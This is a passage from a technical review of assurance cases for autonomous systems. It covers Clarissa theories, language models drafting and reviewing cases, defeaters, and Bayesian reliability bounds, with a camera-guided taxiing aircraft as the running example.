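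Eleven of the 17 listed properties specify a quantity to calculate, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, but set no limit on it, so someone still has to decide which values are acceptable.

### Reusable theories in Clarissa

Clarissa is a set of methods and tools for assurance cases that Honeywell, Adelard and others developed for DARPA. It follows Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach. The author of a case assembles much of the argument from reusable pieces, which *CLARISSA* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues) calls theories, rather than deriving it from a design model. Each theory has its own justification and lists the conditions for using it, the evidence the user must supply and the objections to expect.

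Their main example is an assurance case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies small drones. The full case uses four theories. One concerns static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Its claim has blanks for the tool, the code, the property and the environment. For ArduCopter, the team filled in the name of a particular analysis tool and attached the evidence the theory requires.

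Specialists can examine a theory thoroughly once, and the reviewers of each case then need only check that the author has applied it properly. A theory for the taxiing network might state when image tests support a limit on errors. It would require evidence that the developers did not train the network on the test images and that these images represent the operating domain.

Clarissa can check part of this automatically. The person writing the case breaks each claim into an object, a property and an environment, for example "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, then translate the case into answer set programming, a form of logic programming that derives conclusions from facts and rules, including rules with exceptions. The table gives examples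 of what the program can check.

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct use of a theory | Each property in the case matches the theory, and each blank contains the right type of object |
| Consistency | Nothing both "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | The software meets its intent, is correct and has no unacceptable effects |
| Completeness | The developers have finished every assessment, including the one for security |
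| Compatible theories | The case does not mix a testing theory for one level of criticality with a coverage theory for another |

If the top-level claim does not follow, the program looks for a proof of the opposite and shows the reason, such as an unresolved objection.

These checks work on labels, so the program can detect that the label "correct" is missing but cannot judge from a test report whether the software deserves it. If the tests and the claim in the taxiing case were both labelled "daylight", the program would find no conflict, even if every test took place at noon. People also have to write the rules for each field, and the program will miss any contradiction that no rule covers. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators, but do not say how many errors their checks found.

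A related research tool, the Synthesis Assistant, builds a whole case within Adelard's editing software. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) lists its inputs as a top-level claim, a description of the system's structure, theories, evidence and possible objections. The tool can generate every case that meets a given constraint and then pick one by cost or complexity. Like the search through hierarchical contract nets, it depends on the quality of its library.

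The Synthesis Assistant also lists evidence and components that the finished case does not use, which could help catch selective use of evidence. For example, if the developers of the taxiing aircraft had a report of failures in the early morning but the case cited only the noon tests, the report would appear on the list.

### Language models as authors

The theories in Clarissa come from specialists, whereas a language model can propose an argument for almost any claim. Chen, Deng and Du (2023) describe *Trusta*, an early tool that combines a language model with programs that check logic. They gave it one sentence about a vehicle that carries goods around a warehouse: "The automatic guided vehicle can stop safely when encountering obstacles." Using GPT-3.5, Trusta produced a tree of 36 nodes, with 23 smaller claims and 13 pieces of evidence.

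The smaller claims were sensible ones about detecting obstacles in time, starting the brakes quickly and choosing a safe response. But the model wrote the evidence nodes from the claims above them, not from test reports or other artifacts. These nodes describe evidence that would be useful to have, and they have the same shape in the diagram as nodes for evidence that exists.

Trusta is more convincing when it checks an argument. If the smaller claims are *F*₁ to *F*ₙ and the larger claim is *F*, a solver searches for values that satisfy

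*F*₁ ∧ *F*₂ ∧ … ∧ *F*ₙ ∧ ¬*F*,

which means that all the smaller claims are true and the larger one is false. If no such values exist, the step is valid.

For the final version of the warehouse case, Chen and colleagues worked with expert users and added specific limits. The vehicle travels at up to 1 metre per second, detects obstacles 3 metres ahead, reacts within 0.1 seconds and slows down by at least 0.18 metres per second every second. In the worst case it needs

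1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 0.18) ≈ 2.88 metres

to stop, so it stops before the obstacle. With a minimum deceleration of 0.17, it would need 3.04 metres and could hit it. The solver can find this kind of error, which a reader of a fluent paragraph about "sufficient braking" would probably miss. It cannot tell whether the real brakes achieve 0.18, so the case still needs evidence for that figure.

The solver needs formulas, and the language model could not always provide them. Of the 20 sentences that Chen and colleagues list from the final case, the model failed on five that contained no explicit limit, such as "The goods on the shelf will not slide", and people wrote those formulas.

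Chen and colleagues compared assurance cases written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 with cases written by people, and found them 50–80% similar. This is weak evidence of quality, because changing "within 3 metres" to "beyond 3 metres" reverses a claim's meaning but barely changes its wording.

Bloomfield tested the translation step on its own, because the Synthesis Assistant also needs claims in a formal language. The model, Google's Gemini Pro, translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a subject, a verb and an object, and then translated the results back into English. Comparing the two English versions gave these results:

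| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

At that rate, a case with 20 claims would contain two or three altered ones. Some alterations removed qualifications, such as shortening "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". The simple format probably caused many of these losses, and Bloomfield suggests trying a richer one. Current models are much better than the ones in both studies, so the error rates are probably out of date.

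Translating back into English can also miss errors. One of the original claims was a phrase with no verb, "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model recorded that the assessment *is adequate* when the author meant that somebody *had performed* it, the English version would repeat "is adequate". A reader could easily accept this, because nothing in the original phrase contradicts it.

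### Arguments that the artifacts do not support

The developers of the taxiing network have no images of the runway intersection, so no test report for it exists. A language model asked to support the claim that the network gives accurate estimates near the intersecting runway might well cite an "intersection test report" anyway, because a good case would have one. An assessor who reads only the diagram would see a complete argument.

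Looking up every cited artifact would catch this error, but generated arguments can go wrong in other ways that need different checks.

| Error | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case cites a report that nobody wrote | Look up each artifact by file and version |
| The report is about another network build or other conditions | Compare the build and conditions in the report with those in the claim |
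| The report is relevant, but the results are bad | Apply a pass rule to its contents |
| The smaller claims are true but do not imply the larger one | Search for a counterexample, with a solver where possible |
| A formula and its description mean different things | Try the formula on examples that should pass and examples that should fail |

Software can do the first three checks if the artifacts are in a structured format. The fourth is harder for claims that are hard to express as formulas, such as the claim that a set of images is representative.

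The fifth error can survive even a careful formal analysis, as the nuclear inspection robot shows. Abeywickrama and colleagues want to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower "caution" mode. Their formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)].

Here *rad* = 1 means warning-level radiation, *sw* = 1 means caution mode, and F means "at some point". The formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is in caution mode at some point during warning-level radiation. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second could satisfy it, while a robot that never encountered raised radiation would fail. Abeywickrama and colleagues also use their other verification tool to check the response to every radiation reading, so the robot's design may be fine. But the plug-in would attach a correct result for this formula to a claim that the formula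 does not express.

A developer can test the checks by deliberately introducing faults into the evidence. Wei and colleagues put an error into a proof about the underwater vehicle and confirmed that their tool marked the evidence as failed. For the taxiing aircraft, a developer could delete a test report, replace it with one for an older build, or raise the reported error rate above the limit. If the case still appears complete after any of these changes, its link to the artifacts is not working.

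Other fields already pair language models with independent checks. At the Shonan meeting that Zheng and colleagues report, Tevfik Bultan described systems that find security flaws by having a language model propose an attack and program analysis test whether it works. Vijay Ganesh described models that represent statements with the same meaning similarly, even when one is formal and the other is in ordinary language. Such a model might flag suspicious translations of claims, though Ganesh presented the idea for mathematics.

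Even if a generated case passed every check, its developers might understand their system less well than if they had written the case themselves. Bloomfield points out that the British nuclear regulator's principles treat a safety case as a way for developers to show they understand their system. Part of that understanding comes from the struggle to write the case. He therefore wants studies of automation to measure its effects on understanding and efficiency separately, and argues that reviewers should concentrate on whether the theories are valid and relevant. For the taxiing aircraft, an assessor could ask the developers to explain, without the tool, why the controller can tolerate nine bad estimates in a row but not ten.

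## Looking for reasons the case may be wrong

People who believe that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, an investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Writing the case became a paperwork exercise. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that an assurance case should include the reasons for doubting it.

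A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may be wrong. The taxiing case might have one of each:

| Target | In the taxiing case | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A claim (the defeater *rebuts* it) | The network's estimates are accurate to within one metre in dry daylight | On clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow crosses the markings |
| A piece of evidence (the defeater *undermines* it) | A log of 300 runs without a dangerous error | The runs used build 26 of the network, but the aircraft carries build 27 |
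| The step between them (the defeater *undercuts* it) | Those 300 runs show that dangerous errors will be rare in service | Every run took place at noon |

A defeater can succeed without showing that the claim is false. If every run took place at noon, the network might still work in the early morning, but nobody has shown that it does. The Clarissa software therefore marks a claim as "unsupported", not false, when such a defeater succeeds. Every claim that depends on it also becomes unsupported, up to the top of the case.

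### Investigating a defeater

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets a reviewer start with a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody must later dismiss the doubt or turn it into a specific defeater, with its own argument and evidence. If the defeater is true, the people who wrote the case have to change it, and perhaps the system. If the defeater is false, they can keep it in the case as a comment, so that an assessor with the same question finds the answer.

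Their example is an electrician who has installed a light. The case for the light divides into claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a sideclaim that nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that all three may work today and fail soon afterwards. The objection is correct, so the revised top claim covers a stated period of use. The taxiing claim would have had the same gap without its end date.

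Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Suppose a reviewer of the taxiing case objects that the centreline paint may wear away. The reply is that an inspector checks the paint every month, but the reviewer then finds that nobody checked it last winter. Each reply has to add information, because denying a claim and then denying the denial only leads back to the original claim.

### Eliminative argumentation

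Some authors build the whole case from defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein based eliminative argumentation on this idea, so that confidence in a claim grows as authors remove reasons to doubt it. Engineers have used the method on real systems, including the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

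Diemert and colleagues illustrate the method with the doubt that a sorting routine may contain a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give only moderate confidence that it does not, because neither can prove the absence of defects. Adding a formal proof would raise the confidence to high. These levels are engineering judgements, and whoever writes the case has to justify them.

Logically, the method is closer to an ordinary assurance case than it looks. Let *N*, *C* and *G* mean that the network, the controller and the steering gear work, and let *S* mean that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. An ordinary case relies on the first statement below, and an eliminative case on the second:

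*N* ∧ *C* ∧ *G* ⇒ *S*

¬*S* ⇒ ¬*N* ∨ ¬*C* ∨ ¬*G*

The second statement means that if the aircraft leaves the taxiway, at least one of the three parts has failed. The paper then refutes all three possibilities. But the two statements are equivalent, so both cases fail if something else, such as ice, can make the aircraft leave the taxiway.

Any advantage of eliminative cases has to come from how people think. Someone who is asked how the aircraft could leave the taxiway is probably more likely to mention ice than someone who is asked to confirm that it stays on. But Diemert and colleagues offer worked examples, which cannot show whether eliminative cases catch more errors. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument that reviewers attack with defeaters, though their software supports both approaches.

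### When to stop looking

Under Assurance 2.0, authors and assessors can stop looking for doubts only when the justification is indefeasible. This means they have considered and countered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision.

Rushby (2017), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, takes the standard from the theory of knowledge, starting with Plato's definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A belief can meet this definition by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Similarly, developers who tested a network only at noon might claim that it works all day and happen to be right. Their justification is still defeasible, because an assessor who learned when the tests took place would no longer accept it.

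Indefeasibility does not require certainty, but the writers of the case must either refute each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual doubt. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system designed to tolerate two faults because the evidence suggests that this is enough for any expected mission. A third fault remains possible, so the writers of the case must record that they know this and why they accept it.

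Anyone who accepts a residual doubt must consider how likely they are to be wrong about it and the worst that could happen if they are. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four classes. The taxiing examples here are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example for the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold for concern | Nobody has tested the intersection, and the system will steer through it |
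| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | A person, not a proof, judged that one warning about the controller's code was a false alarm |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is small enough to stay below the threshold | There are 10 such warnings, not 100 |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | The code has hundreds of warnings about layout |

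Assurance case authors cannot accept a significant doubt as residual, so they have to remove or reduce it. At the final assessment, only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain. The classes depend on a threshold that Bloomfield and Rushby do not set, so two assessors could classify the same doubt differently. Case authors can also estimate residual doubts numerically when they score the case.

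### The list is never complete

A reviewer can always ask whether everyone has missed something. Diemert and colleagues admit that listing doubts only changes the question from whether the smaller claims fully support the larger one to whether the list is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the people who write an assurance case can argue that their search for defeaters (reasons the case may be wrong) was good, for instance because experienced people used a systematic method, and can report what remains as residual doubt. They add that an assessor needs to address only credible doubts that would change the decision. Adelard held workshops to look for defeaters as part of the project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

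These replies are more convincing for the controller than for the network, because engineers can read the controller's code and reason about how it might fail. Fremont and colleagues found the network's trouble with shadows and the intersecting runway by running thousands of simulations, and experts might never have thought of either problem in a meeting. The search for defeaters therefore has to include tests designed to make the learned component fail.

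Having two teams search separately can also give a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 15 defeaters are also 60% of the total, there are 25 altogether. The teams have found 23 between them, so they have missed two. The estimate will be too low if some defeaters are hard for anyone to think of, and those are the most worrying ones.

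The search also has to continue once the system is in use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most advanced AI models, recommends having a quick way to investigate defeaters that appear after deployment, starting with the most significant.

### Defeater Cards

People who maintain a case for years need to know why their predecessors dismissed a doubt. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording this. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly on assurance cases but also on related fields such as AI auditing, and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. They then arranged the form around six questions. A card for the shadow problem might look like this:

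| Part of the card | What the author records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, type, version, date, status | Type: evidence. Status: open |
| What? | The affected claim or evidence, the defeater and its source | Shadows disturb the estimates; found in simulation |
| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | The accuracy claim assumes that the markings look the same all day |
| Who? | The people and tools involved, with their expertise | Two vision engineers and a pilot |
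| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | Clear afternoons, in operation |
| Where? | Component and operating conditions | Camera and network, when the shadow is in view |
| How? | Mitigation, its reliability and limits, residual risks | Retrain with shadow images; shadows of other aircraft remain |

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a small drone and on a molecular program, which performs logic with strands of DNA. They published 12 more cards covering seven systems. They report that filling in the cards exposed hidden assumptions. One assumption in the drone's case was that combining several sensors makes the detection of other aircraft more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. They also found that many defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate.

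The drone card lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter among the causes of the problem, but the mitigation only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The form's separate fields for cause and remedy make this mismatch easy for a reviewer to spot, although they did not prevent it.

Two case studies by the cards' designers show that people can fill them in. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help other teams find more defeaters or save them time. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors list many trivial doubts and omit the serious ones to make a case look robust. A complete set of cards could make such a case more persuasive.

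### Language models as reviewers

Language models can write arguments, and they can also criticise them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published assurance cases: for a lane management system, the part of a self-driving car that predicts other vehicles' paths, a pump for pain medicine, and a messaging server. People had written all four. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard:

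- **Comprehension:** whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.
- **Well-formedness:** whether the structure has errors, such as circular arguments.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** whether the wording is complete and unambiguous.
- **Criticism and defeat:** whether the argument is convincing, and what defeaters it faces.

With three prompt styles and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews. Yu and colleagues had no public set of correct reviews with which to measure accuracy against human reviewers, so one of them rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the average ratings over the four criteria when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review.

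| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models wrote reviews that were much more informative than useful, partly because they criticised the cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not given the models.

In the pump case, two claims mistakenly shared the label G3, one about giving too much medicine and one about giving too little. Only the claim about too much lacked support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified this gap in one review, while Gemini flagged both claims as unsupported. All four models sometimes missed duplicate labels or unsupported claims, and some reviews referred to parts that did not exist in the case.

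The models also scored the cases themselves, and their agreement was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably make fewer errors, but the lack of correct reviews to compare them with would still be a problem.

Human reviewers disagree too. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the CERN system. Two people had rated from 0 to 2 how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. For the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, they chose the same rating 42 times out of 75, or 56%. Both gave mostly top ratings, so they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa,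 which corrects for this, is

κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

This is no better than chance. The highest of the six values was 0.44, for the location of the flaw in the cruise control defeaters.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters that the two reviewers had rated alike, and tested it on others. They report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 out of 1. This score apparently counts a match with either reviewer, since the program scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each one separately. The program gave the top rating about 92% of the time, compared with 55% and 68% for the two reviewers. Whenever the reviewers disagreed about a flaw or a reason in the test set, one of them had given the top rating, so a program that always gave the top rating would have matched one of them every time. The score of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that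 the program can recognise a good defeater.

For now, a language model is more useful for suggesting defeaters than for deciding whether a case has passed. A person can quickly discard a bad suggestion but might not notice a mistaken "no issues found".

### Why the review comes before a score

In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound. An argument is sound if the smaller claims at each step imply the larger one, the evidence is strong enough for the claims it supports, and any remaining doubts are acceptable.

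A simple calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose the taxiing case rests on three claims, about the network, the controller and the emergency brakes, and an assessor has 0.9 confidence in each. One simple scoring method multiplies these figures:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

Deleting the claim about the brakes raises the score to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although it makes the case worse. A reviewer looking for defeaters would object that the two remaining claims no longer imply the top one, but the multiplication does not account for this.

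Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that many scoring methods give implausible results because they are used to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time. They therefore have people check the logic. If a reviewer shows that every taxi run took place at noon, the people who wrote the case must first run tests at other times, narrow the claim, or justify the gap as a residual doubt. The assessor does not take a few points off the score instead.

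## Claims that contain a probability, and keeping them current in service

After reviewers accept the argument for the taxiing aircraft, an assessor still has to consider two numbers. The first is the probability in the top-level claim, which states that the aircraft has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the taxiway during a run. The second is the assessor's confidence that this claim is true. A better network can reduce the chance of leaving the taxiway, but further tests of the same aircraft change only the assessor's confidence.

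Either number alone can mislead. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in the claim, but thinks that if it is false, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. The overall chance of an excursion on the next run could then be as high as

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,000.

This is 100 times the limit in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Tightening the claim to one in ten million at the same confidence would barely change the result, whereas raising the confidence to 99% would reduce it to about one in 90,000. High confidence doesn't help if the claim is weak, because an assessor would still reject the aircraft even if certain that it leaves the taxiway in fewer than one run in ten.

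### Adding up failure rates over the operating domain

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the first kind of number for classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into *m* small cells. For each cell they estimate how often its inputs occur in use, Op, and how often the network misclassifies them, λ. The chance that the network misclassifies the next input is then

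λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

A version of the taxiing network that sorts the aircraft's position into bands is a classifier, so the formula applies to it. Here is the sum for three very large cells, with invented figures and one standard error after each ± sign:

| Cell | Share of frames | Error rate in the cell | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% ± 2% | 0.05% ± 0.01% | 0.04% |
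| Low sun | 15% ± 2% | 2% ± 0.4% | 0.30% |
| Shadow on the markings | 5% ± 1% | 10% ± 2% | 0.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.84% |

The standard errors show how far to trust the total. If a cell's share has standard error *s* and its error rate has standard error *t*, the variance of their product is

λ²*s*² + Op²*t*² + *s*²*t*².

The shadow cell contributes about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to the variance, and all three cells together contribute about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a standard error of 0.16%. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.84% + 1.96 × 0.16%, or about 1.15%. The shadow cell contains 5% of the frames but accounts for about four-fifths of the variance, so more images of shadows would tighten the bound most.

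Adding the variances assumes that all the estimates are independent, but they can't be fully independent because the shares must add up to 100%. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice.

Their real cells are smaller than the smallest distance between two data points with different correct labels, so one label should be correct for the whole cell. They then test the network on many slightly altered inputs within each cell. In their simplest example, the data are points on a square, which they cut into 62,500 cells. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points. Its average error rate over all the cells was 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it during use raised this to 0.49%, because the errors clustered where the data were densest.

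Images have far too many cells to test them all. For a simulated underwater inspection robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image into eight numbers, estimated the pattern of use from those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells. Training the robot's network on deliberately disturbed images lowered its estimated failure rate. On a real wheeled robot that detects traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a network less reliable overall.

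The method has other limits that an assurance case would need to address:

- The data must represent actual use, but developers often collect balanced training sets so that the network learns rare classes too.
- If a cell contains no labelled data, the network's own majority answer becomes the correct label. A network that is consistently wrong there will appear to be consistently right.
- For images, the calculation ignores the uncertainty in each cell's own estimates.
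- It covers classification, and leaves out errors in locating or tracking an object and in the timing of a detection.

For the taxiing aircraft, no cell size separates the labels, because moving one centimetre across the edge of a band changes the correct label but hardly changes the image. Dong and colleagues count every cell with mixed labels as failing, which would make the network look much worse near the edges than it is. The result is also a failure rate per image, whereas the danger on a taxiway comes from errors in consecutive images.

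### What a prior belief adds to failure-free runs

The 3/*n* bound for failure-free runs leaves out everything engineers knew before the first run, such as a proof about the controller or a reliable emergency brake. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior, and its shape strongly affects the answer when a test produces no failures.

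Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less information than a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the system fails in at most one run in 100 million." Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

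Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let the claim be that it is at most a larger value *p*. In the worst case, a system that meets the target ε only just meets it. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, sits just above *p*, where the claim is false but failures are as rare as possible. After *n* runs without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

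For the taxiing aircraft, suppose ε is one hundredth of *p*. The table shows how many failure-free runs the formula requires for 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence in the target ε | For a limit of one in a million | For a limit of one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 520 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 300 |
| 90% | 755,000 | 75 |

The strong prior cuts the test for the top-level claim from 5.7 years of continuous taxiing to about 17 months. A 50% prior barely shortens it compared with the 3/*n* bound, and a sceptical prior makes it longer. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show that a self-driving car causes fatal accidents no more often than American drivers did in 2013, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million miles with a 90% prior belief that the car is 100 times safer than those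 drivers, and 476 million with a 10% prior.

The saving in runs therefore depends on the evidence for the 90% prior. An assessor who started at 95% would need no runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem with no learned component, and on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, had no safety faults. For the taxiing aircraft, most of the prior confidence would have to come from the brakes and the monitor. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how to support strong enough beliefs for cars.

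Two features of the method prevent some common mistakes. First, no number of successful runs can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the system is better than that. Second, a failure greatly increases the number of miles required. To support a limit of about four fatal accidents per billion miles after one such accident, the method requires 3.9 billion miles even with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

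The formula assumes independent runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may influence one another, and shows that several failures in a row require even more testing afterwards. Choosing pessimistic inputs by intuition is risky because, as Zhao and colleagues show, the worst distribution for one question, such as the expected failure rate, can give an optimistic answer to another, such as confidence in a limit.

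### Building confidence in stages

Even 755,000 runs are too many to complete before the first aircraft enters service. For airliners, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes building confidence in stages. A type of aircraft may make between 100 million and a billion flights over its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. But to approve a new type, a regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

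Ten taxiing aircraft that each made ten runs a day would complete about 18,000 runs in the first six months, so the first approval would only need to cover those runs, not the millions that follow. This exposes fewer people while there is little evidence. A good prior is still needed, because confidence in the first period depends almost entirely on the prior.

Later approvals depend on service logs, which can omit important details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even a cautious analysis can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The type of failure also matters on a taxiway, where a needless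 stop causes a delay but a missed stop may let the aircraft run onto the grass.

Deciding which kind of failure occurred is sometimes hard. If the monitor stops the aircraft, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have left the taxiway. Salako and Muhammad note that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from data recorded before the intervention, and that the answer depends on the simulation they use. A log entry of "correct stop" may therefore need a sideclaim about the simulator.

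### Confidence during a taxi run

The methods described so far give one figure for many runs. Asaadi and colleagues calculate confidence repeatedly while the aircraft is taxiing. Their assurance measure is the probability that the aircraft's true cross-track error is currently less than 2 metres. That property does not contain a probability, but the one-in-a-million claim does. For such a claim, their definition makes the measure either 0 or 1, so it cannot represent an assessor's confidence in the claim.

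They calculate the measure with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that repeats for each time step. It works as follows:

1. Divide the runway's width into nine bands, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline.
2. Predict the current band from the previous one and from the taxiing network's previous estimates, which determined the steering.
3. Update the prediction with the current camera image. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, converts the image into a probability for each band. If a separate detector finds the image abnormal, the image is no longer good evidence of position.
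4. Add up the probabilities of the seven inner bands.

The model can also forecast positions without new images. Asaadi and colleagues forecast two seconds ahead, in six equal steps, because an aircraft that passes the 2-metre limit takes about two seconds to run off the side. In one simulated scenario, the measure for the current position was about 95%.

Under their rule, the claim fails when the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%. They chose this figure with their industry partners, using engineering judgement to balance the danger of an excursion against the drawbacks of stopping too often. The system then continues, slows down or stops, depending on the measure and on how likely the aircraft is to run off the side.

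To test the model, they compared its verdicts with the aircraft's true position in a flight simulator, and did the same for the taxiing network's own estimates. The first three rows below come from a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two from one trained in clear weather.

| Test conditions | Violations detected: network | Violations detected: model | False alarms: network | False alarms: model |
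|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The fourth row shows why the aircraft needs more than the network's estimates. Under midday cloud, the network missed 99% of the violations. The model caught nearly all of them, but it raised an alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. Just before noon in clear weather, the model missed one violation in five.

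These tests check whether the alarm was right, but not whether the aircraft is inside the limit 95% of the time when the measure is 95%. An assessor would need to know this before treating the measure as a degree of confidence. The model also depends on the same camera as the network, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both unless the detector recognises the images as abnormal.

In an earlier version of the method that covers only the network, Asaadi and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the error on a new image from the errors on similar images and gives a range of uncertainty. Gaussian processes take a lot of computation for images, so the system-level model uses decision trees.

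### Dynamic assurance cases

An assurance measure can form part of a dynamic assurance case, which changes as information arrives from operation. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which also funded this work on taxiing, made such cases one of its main aims. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, August 2017) presents the plan. Its central idea is conditional evidence, meaning a proof or test result that supports a claim only under certain conditions. Monitors check those conditions while the system runs.

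The presentation included illustrative targets for three phases. A dynamic case would grow from 10 pieces of conditional evidence to 100 and then 1,000, while monitoring's share of the system's resources would fall from 50% to 10%. The number of physical trials, then 10,000 to 100,000, would fall by a factor of 1,000. These were goals for bidders and don't show what the programme achieved. One of the teams, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, described its aim in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* as turning the traditional assurance argument into "a dynamic, operational concept".

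The following example shows how a dynamic case might work for the taxiing aircraft. The 30% rule comes from Asaadi and colleagues, and the other details are illustrative.

| Monitored assumption | Reading | Effect on the case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images resemble the test images | Ten abnormal images in a row | The test results no longer support the accuracy claim | Stop |
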